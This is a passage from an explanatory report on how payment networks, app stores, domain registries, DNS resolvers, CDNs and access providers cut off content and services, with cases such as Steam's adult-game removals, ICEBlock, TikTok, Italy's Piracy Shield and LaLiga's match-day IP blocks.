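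The network's rule alone didn't settle the outcome. The International Game Developers Association recommended Verotel and CCBill to developers as alternative processors. Both accept the major cards, so the same network rules apply to them. Processors that specialise in high-risk shops charge higher fees, which makes the risk of a penalty easier to accept.

### What came back, and what had changed by late 2026

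By 1 August 2025 itch.io had begun to list free adult games again. These were easier to restore than paid games because they don't need a payment processor. Corcoran said paid games would return slowly while talks with payment firms continued, and itch.io suspended Stripe payments for adult content for the foreseeable future.

Mastercard widened the rule in its edition of 2 June 2026, which covers images that AI has generated or software has altered as well as those captured from life (Mastercard, 2026). The edition also adds the unauthorised synthetic depiction of a real person to the list of examples, and it keeps the clause about any other material that Mastercard finds unacceptable.

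In September 2026, after changes to Australia's online safety rules, Valve began requiring Australian users to link a credit card to their Steam account to prove that they are adults. Plunkett (2026), in *Steam Is Asking Australians To Verify They're Adults*, objects that millions of Australians have no credit card. According to Parreno (2026), in *Steam Uses Credit Cards For Age Verification In Australia*, PlayStation and the Epic Games Store accept face scans, and Xbox can rely on the age of a Microsoft account. An adult who can't get a credit card from any bank can therefore lose access to a lawful game on Steam, even if she can pay another way.

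PayPal moved in the other direction, revising its account policies in November 2026, according to *Victory* (Delamater, 2026), an article in the anti-abortion outlet LifeNews. The change followed a complaint to a bank regulator by Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, alleging that PayPal froze accounts over customers' apparent political alignment. The complaint concerned politics, so it may do little for someone who sells erotic comics.

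### WikiLeaks, Pornhub and OnlyFans

Card networks had cut off whole organisations before. In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing leaked US diplomatic cables, and within about two weeks PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. PayPal and Mastercard cited their rules against illegal activity, although no court had convicted WikiLeaks. In January 2011 the US Treasury said it lacked the evidence to put WikiLeaks on a sanctions list, but the blockade continued. WikiLeaks said it had lost 95% of its revenue. The suspicion of illegality was plausible, and WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange pleaded guilty in 2024 to a US charge over leaked documents, but the payment firms had acted more than 13 years before that plea.

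One Icelandic firm, DataCell, did win in court. It collected donations for WikiLeaks, and the card company Valitor closed its account in 2011. DataCell sued for breach of contract, and Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that Valitor had to reopen the account. The claim was against Valitor, which had signed the contract with DataCell, and didn't require Visa or Mastercard to justify anything.

The measures against adult sites in 2020 and 2021 had a stronger basis. In December 2020 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of child sexual abuse on Pornhub, drawing on the experience of Serena Fleites, who was victimised in her early teens. Within a week Mastercard and Visa had blocked their cards on the site. Mastercard said its own investigation had confirmed unlawful material there. Days later Pornhub removed every video from unverified uploaders, which was most of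 its library.

In April 2021 Mastercard announced detailed requirements for all adult sites, which took effect that October. A site had to confirm the age and identity of everyone who uploaded or appeared in material, review content before publishing it and resolve complaints within seven business days. The requirements burdened performers, who had to hand over identity documents. But they were specific enough for a site to work out how to comply, whereas game developers in 2025 had only a phrase about certain kinds of adult content to go on.

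Banks were stricter than the card network, even after it set detailed requirements. In August 2021 OnlyFans, where many sex workers sell subscriptions to their videos, announced a ban on sexually explicit content. Its chief executive, Tim Stokely, blamed banks. He told the *Financial Times* that the company already complied with Mastercard's new rules and that they had played no part in the decision. OnlyFans dropped the plan within a week after an outcry. The episode suggests that complying with the network's rules isn't enough if a cautious bank further down the chain refuses to deal with the business.

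### AI services as customers of the chain

Payment firms had also begun cutting off AI services before the Steam affair. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, Civitai, a site where people share AI models and generate images, lost its card processor in May 2025. From 23 May users could no longer buy the site's currency with a card or start new memberships. 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people used the site to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Tensor.Art, a similar service, then "temporarily" restricted AI models and tools for pornography or for depicting real celebrities. It too cited pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

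Gab's case is harder to judge. Adams reports in *PayPal Bans Controversial Social Media Network, Gab* that PayPal banned the social network in 2018, citing hate speech, after the main suspect in the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting turned out to have used it for antisemitic posts. Gab says its AI service was also cut off from payments in 2025. Gab's own account doesn't establish whether a payment firm objected to its politics, to what the AI produced, or to an ordinary problem such as disputed charges.

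These cases matter for agents because an agent provider that sells subscriptions by card is also a shop, and its acquirer answers to Mastercard for what it sells. Under the 2026 wording of Rule 5.12.7, the acquirer could reasonably ask the provider which images its AI will generate. It could also ask about the purchases the agent makes, though the rule doesn't require it to. The networks' separate rules for payments that agents start will also reach providers through this chain.

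### The case for policing shops through cards

In 2021, Fleites sued Visa and Pornhub's owner, now called Aylo. On 9 July 2026, Wesley Hsu, a federal judge in California, ruled that Visa must face the claim that it knowingly profited from child sexual abuse material on Aylo's sites and conspired to violate a federal trafficking law (McGrady 2026, in *Court*). The ruling means only that the allegations are sufficient for the case to proceed. The court separately dismissed the claims against hedge funds that had lent to Pornhub's parent company (Law360, *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn*). A payment firm that handles individual sales seems to face more legal risk than a lender, and *Cox v. Sony* doesn't help it, because that ruling concerned copyright.

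Fraud also costs money. When a cardholder disputes a charge, her bank (the issuer) can take the money back from the shop's bank (the acquirer), which is called a chargeback. If the shop has vanished, the acquirer bears the loss. Mastercard tightened its standards on scam shops on 24 July 2026, and acquirers must now investigate within 72 hours when certain warning signs appear, according to the payments company Solidgate. Guidance from the processor Checkout.com, *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program*, gives examples of these signs. One is an approval rate that falls by half, or below 30%, over three days in which the shop processed more than 25 purchases. Another is a chargeback file from two or more issuers that mentions a scam. New shops face the strictest thresholds, which will catch some honest beginners. But a shop can count its own declined payments and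 dispute the figures, so these tests are much harder to use as a pretext than a test of harm to a brand.

Collective Shout has a reasonable case too. It had no power to block anything and, like campaigners of every kind, asked private companies to give up some business. Its letter said that a member of its team had documented sexual torture of women and abuse of children in Steam games, and Roper says that academics and specialists in violence against women signed it. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, a critical article, concedes that the rape and incest games had few defenders. Pornhub removed most of its videos within days of losing the card networks, which shows why campaigners go to them.

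### What critics object to

Critics mainly reply that the two campaigns had different targets. Pornhub hosted recordings of real victims, and people used Civitai to make sexual images of real people. The games on Steam and itch.io were fiction, and a game about rape may be a survivor's account of it. This seems to be the strongest objection, because payment firms could distinguish real people from fiction without judging anyone's taste. The distinction also explains why Mastercard's new wording on synthetic likenesses is easier to defend than the rest of the rule.

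The evidence behind the letter was also weak. Players assign the tags on Steam, often as a joke, and Collective Shout didn't answer when 404 Media asked whether its team had played the games to check. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which signed the letter, referred questions about the material to Collective Shout. Ted Litchfield of PC Gamer counted 456 entries for games removed or retired from Steam after 15 July. Most of the offending games appeared twice, and the total included demos, add-ons and unrelated titles, so Valve must have removed well under 456 games over their content. On itch.io, where everything adult disappeared, the developer Boarlord told 404 Media that many trans and queer people had relied on sales there for some or all of their income.

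Mastercard's 2026 rules give shops no right to appeal a penalty. An acquirer can ask the company's Chief Franchise Officer to review one, but it has only 30 days to do so and may have to pay $500, and the officer can decline to act. Only banks and certain network partners can ask for an exception to a rule. Shops can, however, complain directly to Mastercard about how it displays their logos, and Mastercard undertakes to change the display.

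That leaves a contract claim like DataCell's, against whichever firm closed the account. An independent game developer usually lacks even that claim, because the agreement with the processor belongs to a store such as Steam or itch.io. The developer has an agreement only with the store, which can cite its own rule against content that payment firms might reject.

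## How app stores remove apps under pressure

An app store has a contract with every developer whose app it lists, so it can enforce its rules directly, without the chain of banks involved in card payments. The same company writes the rules, applies them and considers complaints. In most of the world, including the United States, Apple's App Store is the only official source of iPhone apps. Google's Play store is the main source of Android apps, but people can install them from elsewhere.

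### From review to removal

Developers must submit every app and update for review before anyone can download it. The store checks whether the app works and follows its guidelines. Apple rejected 1.93 million submissions in 2024 and approved 295,109 of them after the developers fixed the problem, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). An app selling erotic comics would probably fail this review, because Apple and Google both bar pornography from their stores.

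Some app store guidelines are as loose as Mastercard's rule on brand damage. Apple's section on objectionable content, for example, extends to anything "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy", and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about what that covers.

App stores can remove an app after approving it. ICEBlock let people report where they had seen officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Its developer, Joshua Aaron, submitted it to Apple in February 2025. Apple first rejected it, then spent about five weeks examining it, with video calls that included its lawyers, and had approved it by April. This account comes from EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives Aaron's side of a lawsuit against federal officials. Apple removed the app on 2 October 2025, although Aaron says its content and features had not changed.

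Removal stops new downloads. Apple told Aaron that people who already had ICEBlock could keep using it, but could not download it again or restore it from a backup. The developer can't send them updates either, so security flaws remain. More than a million people had signed up, and according to the complaint, many, including Aaron, lost the app when they replaced their iPhones. If a million people had the app and a quarter of those remaining replaced their phones each year without being able to transfer it, 750,000 would still have it after one year and about 560,000 after two. Apple can also disable installed apps remotely, as Steve Jobs confirmed in 2008, but it didn't do so here.

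Each store keeps a separate catalogue for each country, so Apple can remove an app in Russia and keep it available in France. This protects users elsewhere, but it also makes a government's demand easier to accept, because the store loses downloads in only one country.

A developer can ask the store to reconsider. Aaron did so at once, and Apple replied the next day, repeating its original reason without telling him what information the police had supplied or which agency it came from. EU law requires online platforms to have a formal complaint system for the businesses that sell through them. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 48 complaints in the year to 12 July 2025, which Apple took just under four days each on average to handle. Apple removed 82,509 apps worldwide in 2024, so very few developers seem to use the system, just as few users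 contest copyright takedowns.

### Police, local law and public anger

Long before ICEBlock, governments pressed Apple over apps that show where the police are. In *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, Tsai (2025) recalls that Democratic senators asked Apple in 2011 to remove apps showing drink-driving checkpoints. Apple at first said the apps were good for public safety, but banned them after senators criticised the company at a hearing. Tsai, a software developer, writes that he knew of no law prohibiting those apps or ICEBlock.

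HKmap.live was a map on which people in Hong Kong marked police positions during the 2019 protests. Apple rejected it, approved it in early October and removed it within days, after the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, attacked the company. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told staff that the Hong Kong police and some users had given the company credible information that people were using the app to target individual officers. Charles Mok, a Hong Kong legislator, replied that it helped bystanders avoid police violence. Apple published no evidence that would let outsiders judge between the two accounts. The map's website stayed up, and iPhone users could add it to their home screens.

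The pressure to remove VPN apps, which get around national blocks by hiding a user's traffic, came from the law itself. China requires VPN services to have a government licence, and Apple told two US senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps there in 2017. Russia requires VPN services to block sites the state has banned, and in July 2024 Apple removed 25 VPN apps at the request of Roskomnadzor, the Russian internet regulator. Apple said that local law prohibited these apps, which was true, so its reason was not a pretext. The removals still cut people off from news and private communication, which is the purpose of the laws. EMARKETER's *Apple takes down ICE tracking app after government pushback* reports that Apple and Google also removed an app supporting the opposition leader Alexey Navalny in 2021 on orders from Moscow.

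Apple and Google removed Parler in January 2021 after public anger, without an official order. After rioters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January, members of the public and some politicians demanded action against the network, where users had posted threats and plans for violence. Google suspended the app on 8 January. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to present a moderation plan, judged its answer inadequate and removed the app on 9 January. After Parler tightened its moderation, Apple let it back in May 2021, and Google did so in September 2022. Critics saw political bias, but Parler knew what it had to change. Aaron had no similar change to make, because Apple objected to the purpose of his app.

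### ICEBlock and Eyes Up

CNN reported on ICEBlock on 30 June 2025, and downloads rose sharply. Senior officials said the same day that the app invited violence, and Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, warned its developer, Joshua Aaron, to "watch out". Apple took no action for three months. On 24 September a gunman attacked an ICE facility in Dallas, and two detainees died. On 2 October Bondi told Fox News that her department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so. Reuters' *Apple removes ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (2025) calls this a rare removal at the demand of the US federal government.

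Apple cited guideline 1.1.1, which covers defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content about religion, race, gender and similar traits, or about "other targeted groups", particularly in apps that are likely to humiliate, intimidate or harm their targets. In its notice, Apple instead said that officers' locations "can be used to harm" them, which is a much lower standard because almost any map can be used to harm someone. Aaron told 404 Media, in *ICEBlock Owner After Apple Removes App*, that his app was no different from the speed-trap reports in Apple's own Maps and that the First Amendment protected it.

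Apple gave a fuller explanation in a July 2026 letter to Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. In the letter, Apple attributed the decision to concerns about "agent safety", according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Removed ICE Tracking Apps Last Year* (2026). Novaknown's *Apple’s ICE App Sweep Also Removed a Video Archive* (2026) reports that Apple reviewed the apps again because law enforcement gave it information after the Dallas shooting, and concluded that precise locations could be a "potential roadmap for targeted violence".

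The evidence that ICEBlock put officers at risk is mixed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) said that the Dallas gunman had used the app to track agents before the attack. According to Novaknown, the FBI said only that he had researched how to track them. He also fired on a fixed building, which he could have found without an app. Still, the concern was reasonable, because the shooting showed that someone was willing to attack ICE, and a live map of officers in the street would help such a person.

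Concern about revealing officers' whereabouts doesn't explain why Apple removed Eyes Up on 3 October, because the app was an archive of videos of ICE activity and gave no live locations. Google removed ICE-tracking apps on 2 October for policy violations and told Reuters that the Justice Department had not approached it first. Attorney General Pam Bondi testified on 7 October that her department had spoken with both companies. If Google's account is correct, it removed the apps without a request from the department.

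Aaron sued Bondi and other officials on 8 December 2025. The government argues that he has only assumed that its criticism caused the removal, and that Apple had its own reasons. The two sides finished their written arguments in April 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Aaron v. Bondi* showed no ruling by 16 November.

The developer of Eyes Up had more success in a separate case, brought jointly with the organiser of a Facebook group. Gibson and Hefter (2026), in *Rosado v. Bondi*, report that on 17 April a judge barred the officials from pressing their demands while the case continued, finding that they had probably violated the First Amendment. The government settled in November and accepted a permanent injunction, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). The settlement binds officials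 but doesn't require Apple to list the app again.

### The TikTok law

Bondi had no statute requiring Apple to remove ICEBlock, but in TikTok's case Congress passed a law. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (2024) gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell its US business. After that date, the law penalised app stores that distributed or updated TikTok and companies that hosted it, but not its users. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each US user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result.

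TikTok said it had 170 million US users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was $850 billion. The risk of a far smaller penalty would have been enough to persuade a store to remove the app. If a million people had downloaded it after the deadline, the penalty could have reached $5 billion, and even a 1% chance of that would have meant an expected cost of $50 million.

The stated reason for the TikTok law was national security, chiefly the risk that China could collect Americans' data. TikTok pointed out that lawmakers had also objected to what people saw on the app, which suggested that the security reason was a pretext. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, finding that Congress would have passed it because of data collection alone.

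Apple and Google removed TikTok from their US stores the next day. On 20 January, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, but the stores did not restore TikTok until 13 February, after Bondi had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. Their caution was justified, because a later administration could have sued over the same downloads. Apple was still relying on such assurances when Bondi demanded ICEBlock's removal that October. No published record connects the two matters, but a company has a reason to please officials on other matters when they can choose whether to enforce a ruinous penalty against it. TikTok's US business passed to a new joint venture in January 2026.

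### Getting the app somewhere else

Removing an app matters less when people can get it another way. On Android they can install an app from a website or a rival store, which is called sideloading. In 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity before people could install their apps on most Android phones, starting in four countries in September 2026. It later promised that experienced users would still be able to install unverified apps. Identity checks would make it easier to trace people who spread malware, but also to find the developer of an app like ICEBlock.

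American iPhone users have no such route. The complaint says that they can't install apps from outside the App Store unless they break the phone's protections, which works only on some older models. ICEBlock had no website or Android version, partly by Aaron's own choice, so its removal left people with almost no way to get it. Other developers depended less on the App Store. Novaknown, citing WIRED, reports that in October 2025 Eyes Up was still on the web, and that DEICER, another app Apple removed, was on both the web and Google Play.

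The EU's Digital Markets Act made Apple allow rival app stores from March 2024. One of them, AltStore PAL, began offering a pornography app called Hot Tub in February 2025, over Apple's public objection. Developers can therefore reach iPhone users in the EU with apps that Apple would refuse in its own store. But Apple still checks and approves every app in these rival stores, and can withdraw its approval. In 2025 it withdrew approval from iTorrent, a file-sharing app on AltStore PAL, citing sanctions rules. Rival stores have weakened Apple's ability to enforce its own content standards much more than its ability to carry out a government's order.

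### What the transparency reports count

Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 at governments' request, according to Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them, or 59%, followed by Vietnam (335), China (196), South Korea (108), India (54) and the United States (39). Apple had removed seven apps at Russia's request in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 171 in 2024.

Apple's data show which government body made each demand and which law it cited, according to notes in Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, but they don't name the apps. The Russian investigative outlet iStories believes that most of the Russian removals were of VPNs, and Meduza finds indirect support in Google's data, which record 801 demands from Roskomnadzor in 2025. Google's figure counts demands and Apple's counts apps, so the two can't be compared directly.

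Because the 39 American removals aren't listed by name, outsiders can't tell whether they include ICEBlock and Eyes Up. Apple removed ICEBlock under one of its own guidelines, so it could have recorded the removal as an ordinary policy violation. *Apple faces renewed scrutiny over removal of ICEBlock from the App Store* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Raskin challenged Apple's explanation in late September. He also asked for a full list of the apps removed after the Justice Department raised concerns, but Apple had not supplied one by then.

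The figures also leave out apps that never reached a store. Aaron gave up his plan for an Android version after the removal, and that version will not appear in any report. China's figure of 196 is probably a poor measure of how strict its censorship is, because Apple had removed hundreds of VPN apps years earlier and developers have little reason to submit new ones.

### How well the stores' defence holds up

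Apple and Google say that control over apps protects people from malware and fraud, and they have good evidence for this. Apple removed 38,315 apps for fraud in 2024, and Google says it has found more than 50 times as much malware in apps sideloaded from the internet as in apps on Play. But neither company called HKmap.live, Parler, TikTok or ICEBlock malware. A store could scan for malicious code and fraud and leave lawful content alone, which is roughly what Apple does for apps in rival stores in the EU.

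That narrower check would miss some serious harms. "Nudify" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs, may contain no malware, and their victims are sometimes children. Apple began removing them in July 2026 after San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu issued cease-and-desist demands, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple purges AI 'nudify' apps from App Store* (2026). The case for removal was strong, and an official had to make it because Apple's own review had let the apps in.

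The officer-safety argument is weaker, because Apple has not applied it consistently. Waze, Apple Maps and Google Maps still show where drivers have seen police, and a traffic officer at the roadside is as exposed as an immigration officer. Apple could answer that gunmen had not recently attacked traffic officers over their work. That difference would justify removing live maps of ICE officers, at least for a time, but not an archive of old videos.

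## How domain names and hosting are taken away

If the app stores refuse an app, its developer can still offer the service on the web, as the developer of Eyes Up did. A website doesn't have to pass anyone's review, but it stays online only if several companies keep providing services to it.

### The companies behind a website

When the shopper or her agent opens the comic shop's site, the request normally goes like this:

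1. Her computer asks a DNS resolver, a service that looks up domain names, for the numerical address (the IP address) behind the shop's name. Her access provider usually runs the resolver, but she can choose a public one from Google or Cloudflare.
2. If the resolver has no recent answer, it consults the registry, which keeps the master list of names under one ending. Verisign runs the registry for .com. Its entry for the shop shows which servers hold the shop's IP address.
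3. Her access provider carries the request to that address.
4. A content delivery network (CDN) may answer there. It keeps copies of the site close to visitors and absorbs attacks that would overwhelm a small server. Otherwise the request goes to the hosting company that stores the site.

The shop rents its name from a registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy that enters names in the registry's list.

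| Layer | What it can switch off | How precisely | Who can order it | How the site returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | The name, for everyone in the world | The whole domain, including its email | Courts with power over the registry, or the registry under its own policy | The registry restores the name, or the owner takes a new one |
| Registrar | The same | The same | Courts, or the registrar under its contract | The owner corrects the problem or moves the name to another registrar |
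| DNS resolver | The lookup, for people who use that resolver | One domain or subdomain | Courts and regulators | The resolver ends the block; meanwhile, users can switch resolvers |
| Hosting company | The stored site | Anything from one file to a whole account | Courts, copyright owners by notice, or the host under its contract | The owner loads a copy onto another host |
| CDN | Copies and protection from attack | One site or one customer | Courts, or the CDN under its contract | The owner finds another CDN or does without |
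| Access provider | Traffic from its own subscribers | One name, or every site at an IP address | Courts, regulators and, in Italy, rights holders through a state platform | The provider ends the block, or the site moves to another address |

Only the shop and its host can reliably remove a single comic. The domain registry doesn't store the site's pages, so it can only withdraw the whole domain name. In February 2011, US authorities seized mooo.com while pursuing child abuse material. A free service had let thousands of unrelated people create addresses ending in mooo.com, so the seizure took about 84,000 sites offline. For a time, visitors to those sites saw a government banner about child pornography.

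Blocking an IP address can be even less precise, because a CDN may serve thousands of unrelated sites from one address, using the name in each request to tell them apart. An access provider that drops all traffic to the address cuts them all off. In *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, found that the effect varies greatly between companies. A single blocked address at Squarespace, which hosts websites, had 18,592 domains behind it. Cloudflare, one of the largest CDNs, had about 226 affected domains for each blocked address, and Amazon had fewer than three.

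Resolvers can block by name, which avoids that problem, and European authorities now send them blocking orders too. On 15 July 2026 France's Council of State upheld an order requiring Cloudflare's resolver to block sanctioned Russian outlets, but only for users in France, according to EU DisinfoLab (2026). In an earlier Italian case over three torrent sites, Cloudflare objected that a block would apply to the resolver's users everywhere, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare loses appeal against piracy-blocking order in Italian court*.

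How a blocked site can return depends on the order. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, has told access providers to block certain adult sites that lack age checks until they comply, and a court rejected appeals in April 2026. But lifting an order doesn't always end the block. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) found that some access providers went on blocking two Russian media domains after Germany's regulator took them off its list.

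### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy lets rights holders choose what to block. Under a 2023 law, a football league or broadcaster enters a domain name or IP address into a platform called Piracy Shield, with evidence of an illegal stream. Access providers must block it within 30 minutes, and neither they nor AGCOM, the communications regulator, checks the request first. The company that donated the platform is an arm of a law firm that represents Serie A, Italy's top football league, according to *Standing up for the open Internet*, which Nemeroff and Terrell wrote for Cloudflare. Cloudflare is fighting the scheme in court.

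Within a month of its launch in early 2024, Italy's anti-piracy blocking system, Piracy Shield, blocked a Cloudflare IP address and made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. That October, a rights holder listed a Google subdomain that Google Drive and YouTube depended on, and both stopped working in Italy for hours. The October request named a single subdomain, so precise blocking does not prevent outages when someone picks the wrong target.

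AGCOM doesn't publish its block list, so Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute*, used a copy leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub. They checked it against lookup pages run by AGCOM and an Italian access provider, and confirmed 10,918 IP addresses, of which 98.6% were still blocked in June 2025. To find unlisted sites that depended on something on the list, they then searched the DNS records of about 262 million domains, along with 1.8 billion names from security certificates.

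The search found 7,114 such names, of which 1,931 answered a web request. The researchers checked these pages by hand and judged 510 unrelated to streaming and 617 related, but could not classify the other 804. Of the 510 unrelated sites, which included those of a car mechanic and a nunnery, 508 were affected by IP address blocks. The researchers found another 665 unrelated sites that had been affected earlier. Domains stayed affected for about 320 days on average.

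They inferred these blocks from the list and did not test the sites from inside Italy. They probably undercounted, though, because they could classify only sites that still answered, and their DNS records were incomplete.

The blocks last so long partly because IP addresses change hands. A pirate rents an address and abandons it, and the hosting company gives it to a new customer while the Italian block stays in place. One Portuguese hosting firm lost email contact with Italian customers and asked for a new address without knowing that Piracy Shield had blocked the old one. Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, and it has up to five days to do so, but they first have to find out that the block exists.

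Pirates seem to move more easily. Of 6,630 blocked names the researchers could follow, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address not on the list. Piracy Shield has still grown to more than 121,000 domain blocks and 20,000 IP blocks by October 2026, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026).

In December 2025 AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14.25 million for ignoring an order to apply the blocks. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that AGCOM described the refusal as prolonged and repeated, and that one commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against the fine. The law caps such fines at 2% of revenue. Cloudflare says only its Italian revenue should count, which would cap the fine at about €140,000, but AGCOM used worldwide revenue. By Cloudflare's figures, the fine is roughly twice its annual Italian revenue of about €7 million. A company that expects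 such fines has a strong reason to apply every block or leave the country.

Cloudflare argued in court that AGCOM had no authority over a company with its legal seat in Portugal, and that AGCOM had not checked whether the rights holders' reports were reliable. The regional administrative court in Lazio rejected the whole challenge, according to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* dates the judgment to 24 June 2026. Cloudflare said it would appeal to Italy's Council of State. It had won one earlier ruling, in December 2025, when the court ordered AGCOM to share the records behind the blocking orders. By March, AGCOM had offered only a supervised inspection of some of them in Naples, according to Nemeroff and Terrell.

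### Spain's match-day blocks

In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona ordered internet access providers to block IP addresses linked to pirate football streams during matches. LaLiga, the Spanish football league, had requested the order with the television arm of Telefónica, one of Spain's largest access providers. LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, reportedly said in March 2025 that the league blocked about 3,000 addresses every weekend.

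OONI measured the effect using tests that volunteers ran on their own connections in Spain from January to June 2026. It counted an address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90% of attempts to reach it from a Spanish network failed, while fewer than 1% failed from a control point in Frankfurt. On one network, Digi Mobil, it also counted connections intercepted with a false security certificate. It then looked up which of 9.2 million popular domains used those addresses.

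It found 554,507 affected domains, about 6% of the list. In most match periods, blocking 4 to 20 addresses disrupted more than 400,000 domains within an hour. The affected domains included several Amnesty International sites and Australia's register for people who want to bar themselves from gambling.

Cloudflare paid for part of this research, and LaLiga disputes the method. OONI began collecting domain records only in May, so for earlier months it had to assume that sites hadn't moved. It also counted domains that may have remained reachable through another address. The count doesn't measure how many people were affected, and some of the domains, such as an Australian gambling register, probably have few users in Spain. But OONI must also have missed some blocks, because volunteers tested only a small part of the internet. The failures began shortly before kick-off and ended soon after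 the final whistle, which is hard to explain except by match-day blocking.

In March 2025, the Barcelona court refused to annul its order after Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, challenged it. RootedCON then went to the Constitutional Court, which declined on 27 November 2026 to hear the case because it lacked "special constitutional significance". That decision doesn't settle whether the blocks are lawful, as Van der Sar points out in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*. LaLiga said it would continue to protect its broadcasting rights within the current legal framework, according to Europa Press' *El Tribunal Constitucional inadmite los recursos de amparo* (2026). In November, the blocks even made the support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own brand, unreachable.

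Spanish viewers can avoid the blocks with a VPN. In February 2026 LaLiga and Telefónica reportedly obtained orders requiring NordVPN and Proton VPN to block 16 sites for users in Spain, and both companies said nobody had told them about the proceedings. An AI agent that runs on its provider's servers abroad would also avoid the blocks, because its traffic doesn't go through the user's internet provider. A rights holder that has pursued VPNs would have the same reason to pursue agent providers.

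### Cloudflare and Amazon cut off customers

Cloudflare resists blocking orders, but it has dropped customers on its own initiative. In August 2017 a man drove a car into people protesting against a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, and killed Heather Heyer. The *Daily Stormer*, a neo-Nazi site, published an article mocking her. GoDaddy, the site's registrar, told it to leave within a day, and Google cancelled its registration soon after it moved there. On 16 August Cloudflare stopped serving the site too, leaving it exposed to attacks that could knock it offline.

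Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw the *Daily Stormer* off the internet. He added, "No one should have that power," and warned publicly that a few companies would otherwise largely determine what could be online. The site survived on Tor, a network that hides where a site is hosted, and on a succession of other domain names.

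By 2022, Prince had more evidence for his worry. On 31 August that year, he and Alissa Starzak, Cloudflare's head of policy, wrote that its earlier terminations had led to many more demands from authoritarian governments to drop human rights organisations. Some of those governments had quoted Cloudflare's justifications back to it. Prince and Starzak said that security services should work like a utility and shouldn't depend on a customer's opinions.

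In September 2022, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment, much of it against transgender people. Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian streamer whom the forum had targeted, was leading a campaign for Cloudflare to drop it. Cloudflare said it acted because of an immediate threat to human life, and that the campaign was not the direct reason. It called the decision "a dangerous one that we are not comfortable with". Kiwi Farms returned through other providers. Cloudflare's explanation is believable because the threats had become more serious, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have acted as quickly without the campaign.

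Amazon Web Services (AWS) suspended Parler on 10 January 2021, the same weekend that the app stores removed it. Parler lost more from the suspension because AWS hosted the site itself. AWS gave about a day's notice. It said that over several weeks it had told Parler about 98 posts encouraging violence, and that Parler could not moderate them effectively. Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix the problem. On 21 January, a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler came back on 15 February with a smaller host, after five weeks offline.

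According to Sitaraman, American law has traditionally expected companies that provide essential services to publish general rules, give notice, and let people contest an exclusion afterwards. Parler had some of these protections, since it knew which posts AWS objected to and could argue its case before a judge, though only after the shutdown. The *Daily Stormer* had fewer, because Cloudflare's decision depended on one man's judgement that morning. Few people would miss the site, but a company could treat a more sympathetic customer the same way.

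### Court seizures and trusted notifiers

To seize a domain name, US prosecutors must show a judge probable cause and get a warrant. The owner usually learns of the seizure afterwards. The court can direct the order to the registry. Verisign, which runs the .com registry, is an American company, so this works even for a .com name that a foreigner bought from a foreign registrar. The registry then points the name to a government notice, and the owner can contest the seizure in court.

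A judge's approval of a seizure doesn't guarantee that a mistake will be corrected quickly. In November 2010 US authorities seized Dajaz1.com, the domain of a hip-hop blog, for alleged copyright infringement, although its owner said that people in the music industry had sent in some of the songs. The government returned the domain more than a year later, in December 2011, without bringing charges.

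Under a trusted notifier scheme, a registry or registrar gives special weight to complaints from an organisation it trusts, and can suspend a domain name without a court order. In February 2016 Donuts, a company that ran the registries for many newer domain endings, agreed to such a scheme with the Motion Picture Association of America. Before referring a site, the association had to contact the registrar and host, and it had to show that the site was clearly devoted to piracy. It referred about a dozen sites in the first year. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration ran a pilot with Verisign and two other registries against sites that illegally sold opioids, and about 30 sites went offline.

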